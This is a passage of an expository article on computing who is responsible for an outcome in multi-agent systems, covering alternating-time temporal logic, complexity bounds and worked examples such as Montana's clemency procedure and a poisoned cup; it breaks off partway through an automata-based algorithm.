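# Checking by computer who is responsible in multi-agent systems: algorithms, complexity and tools

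## What it means to check responsibility by computer

Checking responsibility by computer is a problem in formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical models to establish properties of systems. A program receives an unwanted outcome and a finite model of a system in which several agents make choices, and works out which agents are responsible for the outcome. An agent can be a person, a public body, a robot or a software component. Whether an agent can properly be blamed is a separate question. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) avoid the word "blameworthiness" because their framework leaves out values and intentions.

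*Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) uses Montana's clemency procedure as its running example, and the procedure is small enough to work through by hand. A prisoner who has exhausted his appeals petitions for release. A Board either denies the petition or recommends it to the Governor, who grants or refuses it. A prisoner who deserves release stays in prison if the Board denies the petition, or if the Board recommends it and the Governor refuses.

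Someone with a model of this procedure can use a checker to answer three questions. Was the Governor responsible for the prisoner staying in prison? How much of the responsibility falls to the Governor, and how much to the Board? Does the procedure allow the prisoner to stay in prison without either of them being responsible?

Who counts as responsible depends on the definition. Under ability-based responsibility, an agent is responsible if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. A Governor who refuses after a recommendation is responsible, since granting the petition would have freed the prisoner. The Board is not responsible in that case, because it could not secure release by itself. If the Board denies the petition instead, nobody is responsible under this definition, because a recommendation would not have bound the Governor and the Governor never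 got a turn. This is called a responsibility void. Many people would say that the Board kept the man in prison, and it is responsible under definitions based on what an agent's choice guaranteed. The opposite problem, diffusion of responsibility, arises if the prisoner is dangerous and release is the bad outcome. Both bodies are then individually responsible, because either could have prevented the release.

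### Models, coalitions and strategies

Shi and Naumov point out that if the Governor in this example decides first and the Board second, the two bodies swap roles, but a table pairing every plan of one with every plan of the other is the same for either order. So the model has to record the order in which the agents move.

A transition system is a finite set of states, a list of the possible steps between them, and a starting state. The Clemency example has four states: *board*, *governor*, *prison* and *free*. Steps lead from *board* to *prison* and *governor*, and from *governor* to *prison* and *free*. The final states, *prison* and *free*, each have a step back to themselves. A run is an endless path from the starting state, such as *board*, *governor*, *prison*, *prison* and so on. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) uses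 lasso-shaped runs, which have a finite opening followed by a repeating loop, so that a program can process a finite description of an infinite failure.

We add agents by giving each state an owner who picks the next step there. The Board owns *board* and the Governor owns *governor*. Baier, Klatt and colleagues treat every state as a separate agent, which suits an engineer looking for the faulty part of a program. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) groups states into larger actors.

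Agents often choose at the same moment, and a state where they do can't be assigned to a single agent. A concurrent game structure can model such states. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008) uses a version in which each agent has a set of possible moves in each state, and a table gives the next state for every combination of moves. In matching pennies, the standard toy example, two agents each put down a coin, and equal faces lead to *match*, unequal ones to *mismatch*. With twenty agents and two moves each, the table needs over a million entries per state, so many models store a short formula instead, which increases computing time.

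A strategy specifies an agent's action after every possible history. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, as in "at *governor*, grant". A coalition is any set of agents, and its strategy consists of one strategy for each member. The coalition can force a goal if it has a strategy that guarantees the goal whatever the other agents do. In matching pennies, the two agents together can force a match, but neither alone can force a match or a mismatch. So even when one agent cannot force an outcome, its opponent may be unable to prevent it, and every mismatch is a void on the ability-based definition.

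Not seeing another agent's choice has the same effect as choosing at the same time. If the second agent chooses after the first but without seeing the first coin, the model has two states that the second agent cannot tell apart. A realistic strategy has to be uniform, meaning that it uses the same action in both states, but heads wins in one and loses in the other.

Goals sort runs into good and bad. Write F for a set of states.

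- A safety goal, □¬F, requires that the run never enter F. Two trains never occupy the same stretch of track; a single bad moment breaks the goal.
- A reachability goal, ◇F, requires that the run enter F at least once. The train gets to a platform eventually; only an endless run that never arrives, say a train circling for ever, breaks the goal.
- A Büchi goal, □◇F, requires that the run enter F infinitely often. The signal keeps returning to green; a run with a million greens and then none fails.

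In a contest over whether a system reaches a bad state, the side trying to prevent it has a safety goal and the side trying to bring it about has a reachability goal. Some papers also use parity goals, which are more general. Each state has a number, and the goal is met if the largest number that keeps recurring is even.

### Model checking and satisfiability

Model checking decides whether a model has a given property. If it does not, the program can usually return a counterexample, a run on which the property fails. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) observe in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* that this shows that a system fails but explains little about why. A counterexample may have thousands of steps, most of them irrelevant to the failure, and responsibility analysis is one way to find the steps or agents that mattered.

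The usual language for questions of power is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), whose formulas express claims such as "coalition A has a strategy to reach this goal". The basic algorithm finds the states from which a coalition can force the system into a goal state. It starts with the set of goal states and repeatedly adds every state from which the coalition has a move that leads into the set whatever the other agents do. It stops when there are no new states to add.

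To check whether the Governor alone can force release in the clemency model, the algorithm starts with a set containing only the goal state, *free*, and adds *governor*. It cannot add *board*, because the Board chooses there. The starting state is outside the set, so the Governor cannot force release. For the Board and Governor together, the set also includes *board*, and they can force release. The running time is proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula, provided the model lists its transitions one by one.

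A satisfiability question asks whether any model makes a given formula true. For example, it might ask whether there can be a procedure in which each of two bodies can keep a prisoner in and neither can release him alone. Montana's procedure is one, so the answer is yes. Asking whether Montana's procedure has a void is model checking, because the model is already given. People who design logics of responsibility need satisfiability because a general law such as "every bad outcome has a responsible agent" holds in all systems exactly when no model satisfies its negation. Satisfiability can be much harder than model checking, since the algorithm isn't given the states and has to find or rule out models of any size. For some logics, no such algorithm exists.

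### Before and after the event

Checking backward responsibility requires a model and a run that has already happened, while checking forward responsibility requires only the model. Baier, Funke and colleagues connect backward responsibility with inspection, when engineers want to know what went wrong, and forward responsibility with design. In philosophy, forward responsibility also includes duties, such as a captain's responsibility for the safety of his ship. The algorithms compute what agents have the power to do, so someone would have to add duties to the model.

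Baier, Funke and Majumdar prove a theorem connecting forward and backward responsibility. They call a coalition forward responsible for a bad outcome if it has a strategy that avoids the outcome on every play and no smaller part of it does. They call it strategically backward responsible for a given play if, at some point in that play, it could still have avoided the outcome given what it knew, and no smaller part of it could. If players never forget what they have seen and done, a coalition is forward responsible exactly when it contains a backward-responsible coalition for every bad play and no smaller part of it does.

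The clemency example illustrates the theorem. If the Board recommends clemency and the Governor refuses it, the Governor alone is backward responsible for the prisoner staying in prison. If the Board denies clemency, only the Board and the Governor together are backward responsible, because release needed both. The Governor alone covers only the first of these histories. The pair covers both, and it is the coalition that meets the forward definition.

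### How hard a question is

Complexity classes group questions by how much time or memory a program needs to answer them as the input grows. In the table, n is the size of the input, and "quick" means in time at most n^k for some fixed k.

| Class | Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A program finds the answer quickly | Can this coalition force release, in a fully listed model? |
| NP | Does something exist that a program can check quickly? | Is there a coalition that cannot secure the goal until this agent joins? |
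| coNP | Does every candidate pass a quick check? | Is this agent's joining useless to every coalition? |
| Δ2 | A quick program may ask a series of NP questions, each depending on earlier answers | Does this agent belong to one of the smallest coalitions that could have prevented the outcome? |
| Σ2 | Exists, then for all | Has the agent a choice that avoids the outcome whatever the others choose? |
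| Π2 | For all, then exists | For every choice of the others, has the agent a reply that avoids the outcome? |
| Π3 | For all, exists, for all | For every way to the bad outcome, is there an agent with a choice that would have avoided it whatever the others did? |
| #P | How many solutions does an NP question have? | For how many coalitions does this agent's joining make the difference? |
| PSPACE | Memory at most n^k, with no limit on time | Who wins a game of n alternating moves? |
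| EXPTIME | Time up to 2 to the power n^k | Who wins an unbounded game whose positions a short program generates? |
| 2EXPTIME | Time up to 2 to the power of 2 to the power n^k | Does some strategy meet a temporal-logic specification against every environment? |
| Undecidable | No program answers correctly on every input | Can several agents with perfect memory, each seeing part of the state, secure a goal together? |

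*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, illustrates the class NP with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a significantly faster way to find one than trying all the groups. Checking responsibility can involve a similar search. It is often quick to check whether a given coalition could have prevented an outcome, but an agent with 40 colleagues has about a trillion possible coalitions to join. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates quickly into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

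The classes from Σ2 to Π3 belong to the polynomial hierarchy, whose levels count how often "exists" and "for all" alternate. The order of the two also matters. In matching pennies, for every side of the coin the first agent may show, there is a side the second can show to match it, so this Π2 statement is true. The second agent has the power to prevent a mismatch only if there is one side it can show that matches whatever the first shows. This Σ2 statement is false. A program can try every combination of two coins, but the higher levels become relevant when there are too many choices to list, for instance when each agent sets fifty switches at once. Comparing bounds from different papers can therefore mislead. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) reports a higher complexity for one of its notions than the NP bound of Baier, Funke and Majumdar, but its models are exponentially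 more compact.

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) restates Toda's theorem that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy reduces to #P, a class of counting problems. Computing how responsible an agent was may therefore be much harder than deciding whether it was responsible, if computing the degree requires counting.

Hardness results below the exponential classes are conditional, because nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE. A proof that a responsibility problem is NP-hard shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would make P equal to NP, which most researchers do not believe. Laroussinie and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume P ≠ NP and that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy do not collapse into one another. EXPTIME-hardness results need no such assumption, because Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that some problems solvable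 in exponential time cannot be solved in polynomial time.

The field relies on such assumptions because it has no tools for proving strong lower bounds outright, as Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He added that some of the stronger assumptions might be false, including the strong exponential-time hypothesis. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted both that hypothesis and the weaker exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of satisfying a logical formula with three variables per clause. The weaker hypothesis held that 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0, where n is now the number of variables. The new algorithm takes time roughly 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n), which is less than exponential but still more than any polynomial, so "NP-complete" can no longer be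 explained as "takes exponential time". Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the speedup does not extend to all of NP, because travelling salesman and similar problems grow too much when translated to 3-SAT.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that concerns computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. This does not settle P versus NP, since algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation. Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post of 25 November 2026 that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Fortnow also believes P ≠ NP, but expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

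A proof of P ≠ NP would establish that the NP-hard checking problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but it would not slow down any existing checker. NP-hardness concerns worst-case inputs, and Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, solvers can do well on the problems people actually have.

The choice of definition has a more direct effect on the cost, because it fixes which of these questions the checker must answer. The main candidates are:

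- An agent is responsible if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did.
- An agent is responsible if it passed over a strategy that was better at avoiding the outcome than the one it used.
- An agent is responsible if its choice guaranteed an outcome that was not inevitable; this is the "seeing to it that" of STIT logics.
- An agent's responsibility is greater the fewer other things would have had to change before its own choice made the difference.
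- An agent's responsibility is its Shapley value, its average contribution to the power of coalitions to avoid the outcome.
- In a security protocol, the responsible parties are those whose departures from the prescribed steps caused the violation, and the verdict names them.

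## Responsible because able to prevent it

Ability-based responsibility rests on the idea that if a group could have prevented an outcome whatever everyone else did, the outcome happened only because the group let it. *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings* (Bulling and Dastani, 2013) developed this idea for groups whose members all choose once, simultaneously. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) extended it to longer histories in which agents may not see everything that matters.

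Defining responsibility as the ability to prevent an outcome has several advantages. People who could not have acted otherwise are not responsible. Yazdanpanah and colleagues discuss someone who shoots another person under the influence of medication, and who is not responsible because he had no strategy that avoided the shooting. The definition also covers omissions, since a group that did nothing had as much power to prevent the outcome as one that did something foolish. After almost any disaster, we can find someone whose different choice would have helped if others had happened to cooperate. The definition does not hold that person responsible, because they had no strategy that worked whatever the others did. Finally, it depends only on strategic power, which model checkers already compute, so the model does not need to include motives.

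The definition applies to groups because single agents often have too little power. Bulling and Dastani give the example of two political parties that jointly hold a majority in parliament. They can block a law together, so they are jointly responsible if it passes, even if neither could block it alone. When all agents have perfect information, an avoidable outcome always has a responsible group. We can find one by starting with all the agents, who together could have avoided the outcome, and removing members until removing anyone else would leave the group without that power. The remaining group is never empty, because the outcome occurred. It may have more than one member, though, so responsibility voids remain possible.

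### From one step to a whole history

Bulling and Dastani distinguish two strengths of responsibility. A coalition is *weakly responsible* for an outcome if it can prevent the outcome and no smaller part of it can. It is *responsible* if it can prevent the outcome and every other coalition that can do so contains it. An outcome may have many weakly responsible coalitions but at most one responsible coalition.

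In Bulling and Dastani's example, two drivers can each drive or wait, and they crash if both drive. A relative of the second driver can also prevent the crash by poisoning him so that he cannot drive. Each of the three can prevent the crash alone, so each is weakly responsible, including the relative, and no coalition is responsible in the strict sense. Bulling and Dastani accept this result because they intend their notion of responsibility to have no moral connotations. A modeller who thinks that poisoning should not count as an option has to remove it from the model.

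Bulling and Dastani call the agents who belong to every weakly responsible coalition the *most responsible coalition*. If the weakly responsible coalitions are {1, 2, 3} and {2, 4}, the most responsible coalition is {2}. In the car crash, it is empty. They left the complexity of their notions to future work, but the calculation is short for a model that lists the result of every combination of actions. Extra members never reduce a coalition's power, so an agent belongs to every preventing coalition exactly when all the other agents together could not have prevented the outcome. Checking this takes one pass through the table per agent. If the most responsible coalition can itself prevent the outcome, it is the responsible coalition in the strict sense. Otherwise, there is none.

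Yazdanpanah and colleagues keep the weak version and add time and hidden information. Let S be the set of bad states and h a history that ends in S. A coalition Γ is responsible for S on h if:

1. at some state of h, Γ had a uniform memoryless strategy that would have kept the system out of S for ever, whatever the others did; and
2. no smaller part of Γ meets condition 1.

### The poisoned cup

Four community leaders, N, E, W and S, visit a king. N has a pill with 1 gram of poison and E has one with 3 grams. W and S have pills with 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. A gram of antidote cancels a gram of poison, but a surplus of 4 grams of either is deadly. N and E get access to the king's wine first, and each independently decides whether to drop their pill in. W and S then do the same without knowing what is in the cup. All four drop their pills, which leaves a surplus of 4 grams of antidote,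 and the king dies.

The table gives the king's fate for all sixteen combinations.

| In the cup after N and E | Neither W nor S adds | Only W adds | Only S adds | Both add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | lives | lives | dies | dies |
| N's 1 gram | lives | lives | dies | dies |
| E's 3 grams | lives | lives | lives | dies |
| Both, 4 grams | dies | lives | lives | dies |

No leader could have saved the king alone. Four groups could have:

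- **WS**: W adds his pill and S does not. The king lives in every row.
- **NS**: both keep their pills. Whatever E and W do, the surplus is at most 3 grams.
- **ES**: both keep their pills, with the same result whatever N and W do.
- **NEW**: E adds his pill while N and W keep theirs. The cup then holds 3 grams of poison, or 2 grams of surplus antidote if S adds his.

Every other group either contains one of these or can't guarantee the king's survival. For example, N and E together can't guarantee it, because the king dies in every row if W and S both add their pills. So these four are the responsible groups. If we divide the responsibility by Shapley value, S gets half and the others get a sixth each.

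Yazdanpanah and colleagues say the group NW is absent because it does not know what E and S do. But N and W would fail even if W could look into the cup, because E might keep his pill and S might add his. The result is the same four groups even if everyone can see everything that has already happened, so the cup example illustrates group power better than hidden information.

A safe with a password is a better test of the epistemic part. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, point out that someone can know that some password opens a safe without knowing which one. Suppose a person has one attempt to open the safe and so prevent a disaster. "Type 4821" is a uniform strategy, since it prescribes the same action whatever the password is. If the password happens to be 4821, the strategy works from the actual state, which is all condition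 1 requires. So the 2019 definition, taken literally, makes this person responsible for failing to guess. Gladyshev and colleagues require the group to know which action would have worked, so the action must succeed in every state its members consider possible. Bulling and Dastani had a similar requirement in a variant of their definition. The cup example also meets the stricter requirement, because all four groups have a strategy at the start, when everyone knows the state.

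### Turning the definition into a checker

Yazdanpanah and colleagues translate their definition into ATLir, the version of alternating-time temporal logic for agents with imperfect information and memoryless strategies. The formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩□¬φ means that Γ has a strategy that keeps φ false for ever. For the cup, φ is "the king is dead". Given a history that ends in state q, the group Γ is responsible for φ if:

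1. φ is true at q; and
2. at some state q′ of the history, ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩□¬φ is true, while ⟨⟨Γ′⟩⟩□¬φ is false for every smaller part Γ′ of Γ.

A checker needs one call to an ATLir model checker for the first condition. Then, at each of the k states before the last, it makes one call for Γ and one for each group formed by removing a single member of Γ, for a total of 1 + k(1 + |Γ|) calls. It does not have to try even smaller groups, because if one of them had the power to avoid φ, any larger group containing it would too. The cup's history has two states before the king's death, so checking NEW takes nine calls and checking WS takes seven. The formula covers one named group, and checking all fifteen non-empty groups takes 109 calls.

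In *I Would If I Could* (2026), a call guesses a uniform strategy for the group and deletes the transitions that the strategy rules out. A standard labelling algorithm then quickly checks that every remaining path has the desired property. The guess makes this an NP question. The basic ATL algorithm needs no guess, but it picks an action separately in each state, so the resulting strategy may not be uniform. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) notes that when information is hidden, the problem is hard in practice as well as in theory.

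### Smaller at which moment?

The definition and its logical translation differ in one detail. Condition 2 of the definition excludes a group if a smaller part of it could have prevented the outcome at any point in the history, while the translation covers smaller groups only at the same state q′.

The definition and the logical test give different results for the clemency procedure. In the history where the Board recommends release and the Governor refuses, only the Governor is responsible under the definition, as he is for Baier, Funke and Majumdar. He could have secured release alone at one point in the history, so the pair of Board and Governor is too large. The logical test accepts both the Governor alone and the pair, because at the starting state neither body could secure release without the other.

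Yazdanpanah and colleagues also state a theorem that a group is backward responsible on a history exactly when it is forward responsible at one of the history's states. The theorem holds only on the logical test's reading. On the definition's reading, backward responsibility still implies forward responsibility at some state, but the converse fails, since the Board and Governor are forward responsible at the start but not backward responsible afterwards.

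The choice affects the list of responsible groups but not the Shapley shares. The calculation gives full value to every group that contains a responsible one, so the pair, which contains the Governor, gets full value either way. The number of calls also stays the same, because the checker runs the same queries and only combines the results differently.

### Where the difficulty lies

Yazdanpanah and colleagues prove that checking whether a group is responsible for φ is Δ2-complete in the combined size of the model, the formula and the history. In the theorem, φ can be any ATLir formula, so the outcome can itself be a claim about what certain agents can do.

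The upper bound follows from the procedure, because ATLir model checking is in Δ2 and a program that makes 1 + k(1 + |Γ|) model-checking calls stays within that class.

The proof of the lower bound adapts a construction from Jamroga and Dix's *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed ΔP2-complete*. Jamroga and Dix start from SNSAT, a chain of satisfiability questions in which each formula may refer to the answers to earlier ones. They turn any such chain into a model M and a formula Φ that is true at the start of M exactly when the last answer in the chain is yes.

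Yazdanpanah and colleagues add a new state in front of M and give control of it to a new agent, i, who can stay there forever or move on to the start of M. Φ is false in the new state because it requires some agents to be able to reach a certain kind of state inside M, and i can keep them out. So i can keep Φ false forever by staying. In the history where i moves on to the start of M, i is responsible exactly when Φ is true there. If Φ is false, the outcome has not occurred, and if it is true, i could have avoided it while the only smaller group, the empty one, could not. A program that decides whether i is responsible therefore also solves SNSAT.

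In this construction, a single agent has one obvious way to avoid the outcome, so the only hard part is checking whether Φ is true at the end, that is, whether the bad outcome happened. This check is hard only because Φ is a nested claim about abilities. A warning note to *Model Checking Strategic Abilities of Agents under Incomplete Information* also suggests that nesting causes the difficulty, because the note restricts that paper's results to "Positive ATLir", a fragment in which negation may apply only to simple propositions and never to claims about ability.

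Most inquiries concern simpler outcomes, such as a king's death, and the upper bound for these is lower. A checker can tell from the last state whether the king is dead, and it needs only one NP query to determine whether a group could have prevented his death from a given state. No query depends on the answer to another, so the checker can make all k(1 + |Γ|) of them in parallel. The problem is therefore solvable in polynomial time with parallel NP queries. This class is contained in Δ2, and most complexity theorists believe it is strictly smaller.

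On the definition's own reading of minimality, two questions are enough:

- Is there a state on the history at which Γ had a preventing strategy?
- Is there a state, and a member of Γ, such that Γ without that member had one?

Both questions are in NP, because a program can guess the state, the member and the strategy together and then check the guess. Γ is responsible if the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no.

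Checking responsibility is NP-hard even for a single agent and a plain outcome, as a reduction from 3-SAT shows. Any 3-SAT formula can be turned into a game in which an opponent picks a clause and the agent picks a variable in that clause. The agent must then give the variable a value when it can no longer tell which clause the opponent picked. A uniform memoryless strategy gives each variable a single value, so the agent has a winning strategy exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. If the agent can choose at the outset between playing and conceding, and it concedes, it is responsible for its defeat exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

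This hardness comes from the agents' imperfect information. With perfect information, ATL model checking is P-complete in the size of the model, according to *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them*, so the whole check takes polynomial time. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) shows that no algorithm can solve the problem when agents have imperfect information and remember everything.

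### The poisoned canteen

A traveller is about to cross a desert. One enemy, E1, poisons the water in his canteen. A second enemy, E2, later empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. Who is responsible for his death?

Under the 2019 definition, neither enemy is responsible alone. By the time E2 acted, the traveller was going to die whether or not E2 emptied the canteen. E1 could have left the water clean, but E2 might still have poured it away. Only the two together could have guaranteed the traveller's survival, so the pair is responsible. The Shapley value assigns each of them half of the responsibility.

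Many people would object that E2 killed the traveller and E1 merely tried to. Chockler and Halpern's causal definition fits that view. It gives E2 a degree of responsibility of 1 and E1 a degree of 0, because the empty canteen caused the death. Yazdanpanah and colleagues reply by quoting Chockler and Halpern's remark that a definition of responsibility is not right or wrong, only more or less useful. They add that Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, based on what an agent believed. If E1 was certain that the traveller would die of the poison, E1's degree of blame is 1. E1 can therefore be faulted under both approaches, but the approach of Yazdanpanah and colleagues does not need a model of anyone's beliefs about causes.

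That answer is fair for the original puzzle, but the same game contains worse cases. Suppose E1 leaves the water clean and E2 empties the canteen. E2 could have saved the traveller by leaving the canteen alone, so E2 bears all the responsibility. E1's attempt at murder in the original story halves E2's share, even though E2 does the same thing in both cases.

Now suppose that E1 poisons the water and E2 leaves the canteen alone. The traveller drinks and dies. E1 by himself could not have guaranteed the traveller's survival, because E2 might have emptied the canteen, so the responsible group is again the pair and each enemy gets half. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest using these shares to divide a legal penalty among the members of a group. E2 would then pay half the fine, although he did nothing.

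The definition depends on what a group could have done, but not on which members failed to do their part. This problem also arises in the cup example, where E belongs to the responsible group NEW even though he added his pill, as that group's strategy required.

Bulling and Dastani's earlier paper contains a possible repair. They treat a set of observed actions as evidence and delete from the model every transition that contradicts it. If a group can then no longer prevent the outcome, they hold the group responsible under that evidence. The smallest set of actions that removes the group's power shows which members gave it up. Their version covers a single step, but the idea also applies to the canteen example. Once we fix the fact that E1 poisoned the water, the pair can no longer save the traveller. If we instead fix the fact that E2 left the canteen alone, the pair still can, so the evidence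 implicates only E1.

### When prevention is only probable

The definition also requires a strategy that is certain to work, which is often too strict. Gladyshev and colleagues describe a medical adviser whose patient has a 60% chance of dying if left untreated. Three treatments reduce this to 55%, 30% and 10%. If the adviser picks the first and the patient dies, the adviser is not responsible under the ability-based definition, because no treatment was certain to save the patient.

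They solve this by treating the risk itself as the outcome. In one version, a group is responsible if it knew of a joint action that would have made the harm less likely than it became, and no smaller group knew of one. The adviser is then responsible after choosing either of the two worse treatments, even if the patient survives. This can be too strict. Suppose a self-driving car has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its present speed, 0.005% if it accelerates and none if it pulls into a parking lot. It would be responsible merely for driving on. A second version therefore counts only actions that raise the risk above its earlier level, so the car would be responsible only if it accelerated.

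Model checking for their logic takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. This looks much better than Δ2, but the formulas can be very long. "Some joint action would have reduced the risk" abbreviates a list of all the joint actions, and "no smaller group" abbreviates a list of all the smaller groups, which number over a million for a group of twenty. Removing one member at a time is not always a valid shortcut, because every member has to know that the action works. Adding a poorly informed member can therefore destroy a group's ability, and a small group may have a power that the groups formed by adding one member lack.

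The models are also more restricted. Each state has at most one predecessor, so a system with loops must first be unrolled to a fixed depth, which can make it much larger. The formulas can look back only a fixed number of steps, whereas the 2019 definition covers a history of any length. Gladyshev and colleagues acknowledge that their logic cannot express "at some time in the past".

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) allows the agents' strategies to be random as well. Under its test, an agent is responsible if it belongs to a coalition whose actual strategies guaranteed the outcome, while the other members' strategies alone did not. E2 is therefore not responsible when he leaves the canteen alone, because E1's poisoning guaranteed the death and E2's restraint did not.

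They then measure each agent's degree of responsibility by its average effect on the probability of the outcome, and prove that model checking a logic with such degrees is in PSPACE. The algorithm goes through the coalitions one at a time and keeps only a running total, so it needs little memory even though there are exponentially many coalitions. PSPACE is an upper bound with no matching lower bound, and it applies to outcomes that occur within a fixed number of steps.

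## Responsible because a better strategy was available

An agent can choose badly even when none of its strategies is certain to prevent an outcome. Suppose a robot looks after a plant that should get water exactly once a day, but rain may also water the plant. The robot cannot guarantee the right amount, so under the ability-based definition it is never responsible for a wrong amount, even if it waters morning and evening whatever the weather. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the strategy the agent used with the others it could have used. This preprint was later published as *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (2025).

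The model has one agent and treats everything else as its environment. In the example, the agent is a robot that decides in the morning and again in the evening whether to water, and after each decision it either rains or stays dry. The environment also has a strategy, which fixes the weather for every sequence of choices the robot might make. An environment specification limits which of these strategies are possible, for example by requiring that it rains. Outcomes and specifications are written as formulas of linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), a language for runs that end, with operators such as "next", "until" and "eventually". The earlier paper *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* used plans, which are fixed sequences of actions, whereas a strategy can react to the weather.

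### Passive responsibility and excuses

Let s be the agent's strategy, e the environment's strategy and φ the bad outcome.

- The agent is *passively responsible* for φ if s and e together lead to φ, and some other agent strategy s′ would have avoided φ against the same e.
- It is *inexcusably* passively responsible if, in addition, s′ dominates s. This means that s′ avoids φ against every possible environment strategy against which s avoids it.

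The published version calls these weak and strong passive responsibility. It also covers active responsibility, the "seeing to it" of STIT logics.

The table shows how many times the plant gets water in a day, counting each rain and each watering by the robot separately. The right number is one.

| Robot's strategy | Dry all day | Rain in the morning only | Rain in the evening only | Rain both times |
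|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Water in the morning | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Water in the evening | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Water in the evening if the morning was dry | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Water both times | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Suppose the robot never waters and the day stays dry. It is passively responsible for the wrong amount, since watering once would have given the right amount. But it has an excuse, because if it had rained only in the evening, never watering would have been the only strategy in the table to get the amount right.

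A robot that waters both times has no such excuse. It never gets the amount right, so any strategy that sometimes gets it right dominates it. The robot is inexcusably responsible unless it rains both times, in which case nothing would have helped. A strategy of watering in the evening regardless of the morning's weather is also dominated, because checking the weather first is never worse and is better after a rainy morning.

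### Winning, dominant and best-effort strategies

The comparison of strategies comes from synthesis, the branch of computer science that constructs strategies automatically from a specification. It distinguishes three grades of strategy:

- A *winning* strategy achieves the goal against every possible environment strategy. If the plant needs water at least once, watering in the morning is winning.
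- A *dominant* strategy achieves the goal against every environment strategy against which any agent strategy could. If the plant must get no water at all, never watering is dominant. It fails when it rains, but so does everything else.
- A *best-effort* strategy is one that no other strategy strictly dominates, where strict dominance means succeeding in all the same cases and at least one more. If the plant needs water exactly once, there is no dominant strategy, but never watering is best-effort.

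Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin prove in *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies* that every winning strategy is dominant and every dominant strategy is best-effort. When a winning strategy exists, the winning, dominant and best-effort strategies are the same. A best-effort strategy always exists. An agent following one forces the goal from any point where it can, and otherwise keeps open some course of events that would achieve it.

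An agent risks inexcusable responsibility exactly when its strategy s is not best-effort for avoiding φ. Suppose the agent is inexcusably responsible against some environment strategy e. Then some strategy s′ avoids φ wherever s does, and also against e, where s fails, so s′ strictly dominates s. Conversely, if some s′ strictly dominates s, then s′ avoids φ against some environment strategy where s does not, and the agent is inexcusably responsible against that environment strategy. A similar argument shows that an agent risks plain passive responsibility exactly when its strategy is not dominant.

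The agent can therefore always avoid inexcusable responsibility, but it often cannot rule out passive responsibility. De Giacomo and colleagues say that dominant strategies rarely exist. Aminof and colleagues show that tightening the environment specification never removes a dominant strategy and may add some.

### Before the event and after it

Investigators who know the environment's strategy can apply the two definitions directly. They rarely do know it, because a run shows how the environment responded to the agent's actions, but not how it would have responded to other actions. When only the history is available, De Giacomo and colleagues hold the agent responsible if it would be responsible under at least one environment strategy that fits the history.

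This standard is easy to meet. If Montana's Board denies a prisoner's petition, it is passively responsible for the prisoner staying in prison, because the Governor might have granted the petition had the Board recommended it, even if he never would have. The Board also has no excuse, because only a recommendation could have freed the prisoner.

Before the event, an agent *anticipates* responsibility if its strategy would make it responsible under at least one possible environment strategy. If no such environment strategy exists, nobody can hold the agent responsible afterwards.

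The history version of inexcusable responsibility has a flaw that affects implementations, because the theorem behind the algorithm doesn't match the definition. The definition compares strategies against every environment that was possible when the agent chose, while the theorem compares them only against environments that fit the history. The agent's strategy led to the bad outcome in all of those that fit, so any alternative that avoids it in at least one of them counts as better. The robot that never waters has an excuse on a dry day under the definition, but not under the theorem's test. For a completed run, that test gives the same answers as the test for plain passive responsibility.

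A checker can follow the definition by examining each choice on the actual history. It tests whether a different action would have guaranteed success where the agent's strategy could fail, or made success possible where the strategy was bound to fail.

### Two algorithms

The first algorithm checks plain passive responsibility from a history, where the definition and the theorem agree. It uses automata, finite machines that read a run step by step and accept or reject it.

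1. Make a second copy of every variable, so that one sequence describes two runs side by side: the actual run and an alternative.
2. Build an automaton that accepts the first run if φ occurs, and another that accepts the second run if φ does not occur.
3. Build an automaton for the environment specification and the history together. Delete every transition after which the environment could no longer guarantee to respect them. Apply the result to both runs.
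4. Require the first run to follow the agent's strategy.
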